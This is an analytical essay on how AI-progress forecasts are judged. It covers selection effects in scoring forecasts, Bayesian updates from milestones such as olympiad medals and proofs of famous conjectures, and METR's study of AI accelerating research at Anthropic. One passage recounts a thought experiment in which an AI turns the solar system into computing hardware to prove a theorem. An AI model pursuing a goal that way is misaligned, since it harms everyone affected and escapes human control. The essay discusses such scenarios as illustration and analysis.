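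Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to measure how badly this habit can mislead. Each outcome combined a predictable part with random noise. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that forecaster's prediction.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
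|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores about four times worse than the perfect forecaster overall but scores better on the extreme outcomes. Similarly, a person who predicts an AI breakthrough every year will look like the best forecaster to anyone who checks only after breakthroughs. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate.

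Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast, never by outcome. For AI, that would mean collecting every event that a forecaster gave a probability of, say, 5% to 10%, and counting how many occurred.

### Choosing questions and targets

People tend to write forecasting questions about tests on which models have just begun to score. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and steep in the middle. On the simplest such curve, the speed of progress at a score *s* is proportional to

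*s × (1 − s)*

so scores rise about five times as fast at 50% as at 5%. Forecasters who extend recent gains in a straight line will be too low on a test at 5% and too high on a test at 90%. If most questions are about tests near the bottom of the curve, most of the errors will point the same way.

Unlike censoring, the choice of questions doesn't excuse the forecasters' errors, because they saw each question before answering and could consider why someone was asking it. A calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on any set of questions chosen before the outcomes occur, unless the person choosing them has inside knowledge. The choice of questions does matter when readers draw conclusions about AI in general.

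In Prieto's results for the Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and they showed no overall bias. They would have looked too cautious about AI if the tournament had included only benchmark questions, and too optimistic if it had included only questions about computing power.

Laboratories also aim at milestones that people have already named, because reaching them brings publicity. This is presumably part of why OpenAI set its agents to work on all six open Millennium problems. AI may therefore reach famous targets sooner than obscure ones of the same difficulty. Dillon found the reverse on some questions, where scores rose less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried.

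Working to raise scores on a benchmark doesn't always make progress on it faster than forecast. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. The 2025 result was still 7 points below the median forecast.

A count of failed attempts would help to show how much targeting matters. That count is available for the Millennium problems in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried six and solved one. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts from October, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the system tried.

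### Loose resolution, old entries and the choice of forecaster

People often judge a forecast by a striking result that doesn't meet the forecast question's conditions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median in June 2026 was December 2035. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution three months later, but the question can't resolve until a journal publishes the proof, so the announcement alone doesn't show that the forecast was nine years too late. The much-quoted Metaculus question on olympiad gold requires an open-source AI, so the medals of July 2025 did not resolve it.

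The choice of judge can affect the verdict even when the judge follows the forecast's wording. Levermore counted ten milestones achieved, compared with nine expected, but thought the number achieved could be anywhere from seven to 15. A strict judge could conclude that the researchers of 2016 had been slightly too optimistic, and a lenient one that they had been far too cautious. Judges who don't know the forecasts would be less likely to be biased in either direction.

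Old entries make platform forecasts look worse than current opinion. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* notes that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button for confirming them. Metaculus has since let users withdraw forecasts they no longer want to update. In a small crowd, a few such changes can move the median. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of forecasters on the Millennium question fell from 20 to 17, and the median date became six months later. Surveys such as LEAP avoid the problem by collecting all their answers within a few weeks.

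The size of a miss also depends on which forecast a writer picks. The Riemann proof came 33 years before the Metaculus date of December 2059. But in February 2026, a thinly traded Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, stood at about 25%, and its rules required publication in a prestigious journal. By that forecast, the proof was only mildly surprising. Neither number is typical, and a fair account would give both.

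The most pessimistic forecaster is the least informative benchmark, because almost any success would surprise a committed sceptic. Häggström avoids relying on such a benchmark by stressing that the proof astonished many people besides well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

### Selection that makes progress look late

Selection can also make progress look late. Ford's promise of driverless cars and Musk's prediction of superhuman AI were public and had dates, so journalists could easily report that they had failed. Lists of the most prominent predictions have the same flaw as lists of surprising breakthroughs, because both leave out ordinary forecasts.

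Successes can also drop out of the record. Once a test becomes too easy, evaluators stop running it, and nobody hurries to resolve the remaining forecasting questions about it. The Metaculus question on MATH scores for June 2025 is still officially unresolved, although models had almost reached the maximum score by then. Dillon mentions a question where a system had met the technical target, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal as the rules required. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt lists MMLU among the tests with undocumented progress. Several known methods would probably have raised the 2023 score, but nobody had formally reported using them.

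It isn't always clear which way missing answers bias the results. Someone who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would soon have answers, but 18 months later none did. Leaving them out made progress look faster than it was if most of the answers were "no", but slower if systems had reached the targets.

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which covers many topics, finds that people on Metaculus and a similar website, PredictionBook, tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. If forecasters underestimate AI progress, that differs from their usual tendency.

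### How far the replies reach

Selection cannot explain every error, and the forecasts for MATH and MMLU really were too low. Hypermind's organisers fixed their four benchmark questions in advance and published all four results, including two with much smaller errors. The XPT's organisers also chose their exam questions before anyone knew the scores. These questions were about the best score on a set date, which exists whether it is high or low, so censoring does not affect them.

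Steinhardt's group had created MATH as a test that models of the time could barely attempt, and the XPT then reused both MATH and MMLU. The two sets of forecasts therefore aren't independent evidence that AI in general was moving faster than expected. On Hypermind's question about resistance to misleading images, progress was slower than forecast.

Yudkowsky has a different reply for mathematics. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky writes that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result most often named in advance, over three decades, as a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. With earlier successes, one could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for it, but that suspicion would not apply to a problem people had singled out long before.

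The Metaculus forecasts from November 2025 suggest how much this matters. If the Riemann hypothesis had a median of 34 years and a constant chance of falling each year, its chance of falling within the next year was

*1 − 0.5^(1/34) ≈ 2%*

If any of six such problems could have served as the example, the chance that at least one would be solved by coincidence is about 12%, compared with about 2% for a single problem named in advance.

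People can name a problem without predicting when anyone will solve it. In a well-known thought experiment, described in *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The story illustrates a badly chosen goal, and it contains no date and no claim that a proof would be a warning sign. Only a count of earlier writings could show how often people named a proof as a warning sign, and what other signs they named.

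The reply also doesn't account for the effect of targeting. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already tried to prove the hypothesis, presumably because it was famous. Yudkowsky is right that this problem wasn't chosen after the fact, but that doesn't show that AI is equally far ahead of forecasts on problems that attract less effort.

### Rules for an unselected comparison

A comparison that avoids these problems would follow five rules:

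1. Use every question from a set that someone fixed before the outcomes.
2. Score only deadlines that have passed. For forecasts of dates, compare the number of arrivals with the number expected by now.
3. Apply the original wording, and give both dates if a looser reading changes the answer.
4. Choose the forecasters before looking at their results, or report all of them, and use only forecasts with a known date of entry.
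5. State the surprise as a probability, because a gap in years can be large even when a forecast is sound.

The claim that forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how fast AI's exam scores would rise holds for Hypermind's crowd in 2021 and the XPT's superforecasters in 2022. Both groups gave low probabilities to the first results on all of their exams. The organisers fixed the questions and dates in advance, and the deadlines up to 2025 have passed, though the XPT's forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet. The wording of the questions worked against the claim, since the rule against calculators excluded a higher MATH score in 2023. The claim is weaker for the Metaculus community, whose July 2022 forecasts for the following year were close.

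The claim that AI solved a Millennium problem 24 years ahead of researchers' expectations does less well. It takes one successful task from the 2023 ESPAI survey and measures the gap in years. The same researchers gave five especially hard tasks, including this one, medians of 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. With constant yearly chances and independent tasks, the probability that AI would do at least one of them within three years was

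*1 − 0.5^(3/12 + 3/17 + 3/19 + 3/22 + 3/27) ≈ 44%*

A constant yearly chance is a generous assumption for the researchers, who probably thought success was less likely in the early years. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, the probability falls to about 10%. An outcome with a probability between 10% and 44% counts somewhat against the researchers' forecasts, but far less than a gap of 24 years suggests. Scoring all 39 tasks would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it.

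## What early milestones imply for transformative AI

Forecasters who were wrong about olympiad medals and famous theorems may also be wrong about transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The argument has four steps:

1. AI reached many milestones earlier than forecasters expected.
2. The same people, or the same methods, produce the forecasts of transformative AI.
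3. Whatever made the milestone forecasts too late makes the forecasts of transformative AI too late as well.
4. The dates for transformative AI should therefore move closer.

The record supports the claim that milestones arrived earlier than forecast for difficult written problems in mathematics, science and programming, but not for robots, driverless cars or computing power. Even where the forecast dates were too late, selection effects exaggerate the gap in years.

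### The same people, answering different questions

The same people largely make the forecasts for both early milestones and transformative AI. The researchers who expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium problem also gave ESPAI its 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The XPT's participants, who thought AI was very unlikely to win olympiad gold by 2025, also predicted when much more powerful AI would arrive.

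*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives median dates for "advanced AI" of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI experts who answered. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a hard Atari game within 100 hours of play.

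In a survey just after the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, only a 3.8% chance by 2070. Their answers are not fully consistent, because they also gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100, and the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. But the gap between their 2060 date for advanced AI and the 3.8% chance of transformation by 2070 is too large to be a mistake. Most superforecasters evidently thought that a system could pass demanding tests without soon transforming the economy. On that view, an early olympiad medal is a good reason to expect AI to pass other tests sooner, but a weak reason to expect faster economic growth.

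Some forecasts of transformative AI use a different method, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative system. With Cotra's inputs, the model gave about a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. With the XPT superforecasters' figures for some of the inputs, it gives about 20%. Errors in forecasts about olympiad problems are little evidence about a forecast of this kind. In the 2020–21 Metaculus tournament, forecasters overestimated growth in computing power, which is the opposite of the error in the olympiad forecasts.

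Several XPT teams had already listed faster-than-predicted recent progress among their reasons for expecting advanced AI sooner. Anyone who now moves the XPT's forecast dates earlier for that reason is partly counting it twice.

### Christiano's update

Paul Christiano is one of the few people who said in advance how much a milestone should change a forecast of transformative AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote in 2022 that an olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In odds, that is a move from 1:3 to 2:3, so the evidence has a strength, or Bayes factor, of

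*(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75) = 2*

A Bayes factor of 2 means that a gold medal by 2025 is twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. Christiano had given the medal a probability of 8%. The two probabilities that fit both statements are 12.8% and 6.4%, since

*0.25 × 12.8% + 0.75 × 6.4% = 8%*

By the same figures, Christiano's 25% should have fallen only to about 24% if no AI had won gold.

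Doubling the odds can move a forecast date by almost two decades. It raises a 25% probability by 2040 to 40%, which moves the median from about 2065 to about 2046, assuming a constant chance each year from 2022. The same doubling would change a sceptic's forecast much less, raising the XPT superforecasters' 3.8% for 2070 to about 7%.

One argument that the factor was reasonable is that general language models won the medals by writing ordinary proofs. Christiano had worried that a program specialised in geometry and inequalities might get lucky, which would have been weaker evidence about AI in general. He also thought a medal would show that progress depends more on engineering effort than on steadily building larger models, so he expected to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%.

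But the medals came at the last of the four contests the forecast covered, and without solving the hardest problem, so Christiano's own rule calls for a smaller update. Once companies started investing in theorem proving, a medal was also fairly likely whether or not transformative AI was near. Multiplying the odds by about 1.5 seems easier to defend, and would raise a 25% probability to 33%.

The gold-level results in mathematics, informatics and the ICPC came from closely related models, so someone who already knew about the mathematics medal should have changed their estimate only slightly after the other two. Applying the factor again for each later success would wrongly treat the three results as separate pieces of evidence. It would multiply the odds by 8, raising a probability of 25% to 73%.

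### A bet that made milestones the test

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought dangerously capable AI might be only years away (*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). They were responding to a post that put the chance of this within three to seven years at more than 30%. The following January, Matthew Barnett took the opposite side, betting on AI progress in a wager with Bryan Caplan about AI's exam grades.

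The bet listed seven milestones:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest problems of APPS, a programming benchmark
- an olympiad gold medal
- a training run using $1 billion of hardware or an equally extreme amount of computation
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

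Barnett and Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by January 2026. They also offered a 2030 version at three to one in their own favour, and one person took each bet. The person who took the 2030 bet risked $1,500 to win $500, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline. They would have lost even if they had waited, because a model had passed 90% on MATH by the start of 2025 and the olympiad medals that July met a second milestone. The dishwashing robot and Tesla milestones apparently remain unmet, which fits the wider pattern of slower progress on physical tasks.

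Critics objected at the time that the bet did not test the claim it was meant to challenge, because a person could give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still see no reason to bet at even odds on a list of benchmarks. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that very powerful AI could hardly be imminent if AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems. The writer of the original post countered that an AI could become dangerous by writing software, even if it could not control a car or a robot arm well.

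After Barnett conceded, a reader argued that the bet's outcome should make him accept the short dates he had bet against. He declined, and the logic is on his side. Suppose two or more of the milestones had a 95% chance of arriving by 2026 if dangerous AI was near, and a 60% chance if it was not. Someone who began at 30% for dangerous AI should rise to

*(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 40%*

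If the milestones had not been reached, the same person's estimate should have fallen to about 5%. The bet could have provided strong evidence against short timelines (early expected dates for transformative AI), but only much weaker evidence for them.

Barnett moved his median forecast for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

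The milestones explain only part of the second change. After Minerva's jump on MATH in 2022, Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were simple calculations, and moved his median by just a few years. His *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) gives reasons for the rest. He had built a model of AI progress that produced a median of 2037. He now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by three to ten years instead of 20, and thought AI might speed up AI research. Because of ChatGPT, he also no longer considered long chains of reasoning a serious barrier, although he attributed this change of mind to his earlier ignorance of what models could do.

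He also changed his forecast because almost everyone else was changing theirs. That is sensible for one person, but if many forecasters do it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### Dividing by nine

The crudest way to correct a forecast of human-level AI is to measure how early a milestone came and shrink every other wait by the same factor. ESPAI's researchers expected a Millennium problem to take 27 years, and it took about three, a factor of nine. Their median wait for HLMI was 24 years from October 2023. Dividing gives

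*24 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.7 years*

or mid-2026. That date has passed, and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The method failed because of the milestone chosen. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected to wait five and a half years for laundry folding, and the wait has already passed ten. If the wait for HLMI grew in the same proportion, it would almost double, and HLMI would arrive no earlier than about 2069. Across all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, the forecasts were about right, so a correction based on all of them would leave the HLMI date close to 2047. The same method can therefore give 2026, 2047 or 2069, depending on the milestones used.

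The Millennium problem is a particularly bad guide because HLMI requires *every* task. The fastest task says very little about when the slowest will be finished. Suppose 39 tasks each have a median of ten years, with independent and constant yearly chances. The probability that AI can do all of them after *t* years is

*(1 − 0.5^(t/10))³⁹*

There is an even chance that AI will manage the first task within about three months, but it takes 58 years to reach an even chance that it can do them all. Progress on real tasks has shared causes, so the true gap is smaller, but the whole set would still take longer than the first task. Even if AI could already do everything else, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would not arrive until a robot could wire a house, which researchers surveyed in 2023 expected in about 2040.

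As Hadshar notes, AI could transform the economy while people still do some of the work. The most important tasks to automate may be those in AI research, because an AI that speeds up this research could help automate the remaining tasks sooner, including physical ones. The strongest case for taking the mathematics results seriously depends on this possibility.

### From proofs to AI research

Häggström, a mathematician, writes that the skills behind the 2026 proofs have much in common with those needed for AI research. He says the same of the skills used in software engineering and cybersecurity, the other fields where AI has recently progressed fastest. He thinks that within months AI may be good enough at research to start improving itself in a self-reinforcing cycle. He calls the effect on mathematics "small potatoes" by comparison.

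In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a large stock of partly enriched uranium. The stock is not yet a weapon, but the process that made it may soon produce one.

Much of AI research has a definite test, because a researcher can train a model and measure its score. But this test is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, and it covers only part of the job. In experiments so far, agents beat experienced researchers on some work that a benchmark could score, but fell short on open-ended questions. Skill at checkable problems has therefore carried over to some parts of AI research, although these experiments used models older than the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

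Some people instead conclude from the proof that the problem may have been easier than expected, since AI solved it sooner than expected. Barnett had reacted to MATH in much the same way. Häggström calls this response to the proof "mostly cope" and quotes Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk. Soares grants that the problem may have been easier than people thought, but adds that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than people think.

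Soares's answer is good but incomplete. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so if they misjudged its difficulty, estimates for less-studied problems deserve even less trust. But less trust means a wider range of dates, with more probability on both early and late ones. Concluding that AI research in particular will prove easy also requires believing that it resembles mathematics. Barnett could inspect the MATH data set and see that many problems were simple, but nobody can yet inspect the remaining problems of AI research in that way.

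Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts the link between test results and transformative AI altogether. Epoch AI contrasts his view with that of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Erdil has argued publicly that human-level AI is several decades away, while Lifland's median forecast at the time was around 2031. One crucial disagreement between them is how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, and two people who disagree about that can still forecast the same benchmark scores. This would explain why AI Digest respondents with long timelines predicted benchmark scores as accurately as those with short ones.

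Early milestones therefore can't settle the dispute between Lifland and Erdil. Evidence about usefulness is more relevant, but it is mixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue counts somewhat against his view. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' annualised revenue was almost double what the AI Digest respondents had forecast, even though those respondents were already unusually optimistic about AI.

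### How forecasters changed their dates

In April and May 2026, after the olympiad medals but before the famous proofs, the LEAP panel forecast when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful desk work, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

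The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. *If* it happens by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The widely quoted 2050 therefore corresponds to an overall probability of only

*0.80 × 0.50 = 40%*

and the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

The panel had not forecast an AGI date before, so its answer can't show whether the medals changed anyone's mind. Its ratings of AI's importance in 2040 are more useful for this because it gave them in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The ratings use a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's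 hardly changed. About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

By spring the experts gave a 35% chance that AI in 2040 would be at level 9 or 10, the levels closest to transformative AI, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These forecasts can be consistent if AI transforms society before it beats strong professionals in every desk job, or before most panelists agree that it has done so. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date as the panel's forecast of *transformative* AI makes the panel sound more cautious than it is.

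| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | one system passes four difficult tests | 2060 |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | one system passes four difficult tests | 2046 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | "weak" AGI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | "strong" AGI | 2040 |
| Barnett | December 2022 | world economy grows over 30% in a year | 2047 |
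| ESPAI | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 2027 |

The dates in the table differ partly because they are for different events, so the table doesn't show how one forecast changed over time. The Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis did move earlier as AI solved other famous problems in 2026, but not nearly far enough. If forecasters adjusted too little even for another math problem, they may also be adjusting too little for AGI.

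The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates several times in 2026, mostly because of evidence about programming. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why they had moved their dates for fully automated programming earlier. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought automation required from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

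In August, a month after the first perfect olympiad scores, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. By then they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon must be before it can replace them.

The argument also applies to the same group's record. If early milestones are a reason to move late forecasts earlier, the slower-than-predicted progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured against *AI 2027* is a reason to move that scenario's dates later. Until the autumn of 2026, applying the argument consistently would have meant moving LEAP's 2050 forecast earlier and the scenario's 2027 date later.

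On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all their forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good that a company would rather keep it than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new date came from a study of how fast one company was improving its models, not from the Riemann proof, which came ten days later.

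### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR carried out that study over 11 weeks from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimate that progress had doubled in speed covers well-defined tasks and compares the year since October 2025 with the period before it. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

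A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through more computing power and through better software. Suppose software normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, software progress must then become

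*(2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 3*

times as fast. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, making software progress three times as fast with the same computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

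Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She considers it the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years and writes that, if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution keeps growing quickly, since a constant contribution would produce less progress as improvements became harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, which is weaker than evidence that acceleration will continue.

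The study has a big advantage over a medal or a proof as evidence about transformative AI, because it measures AI's effect on AI research directly and doesn't require assuming that skill in mathematics carries over. Its result also surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been reporting something similar for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

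The size of the acceleration is still very uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change in speed. The case for a lasting change depends on internal models, and outsiders can't check it fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

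Anthropic and METR also read the evidence somewhat differently. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it.

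METR's figure gives a more defensible correction than the factor of nine. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away. If they assumed research would continue at its old speed, and it now runs twice as fast everywhere, those 24 years of progress would take 12, and AGI would arrive in about 2038. A factor of 1.4 gives 2043, and METR's full range gives dates from 2034 to 2048. These dates would be too late if the acceleration grows. They would be too early if the experts had already allowed for some acceleration, other companies are progressing more slowly than Anthropic, or the gains on well-defined tasks do not extend to the rest of professional work.
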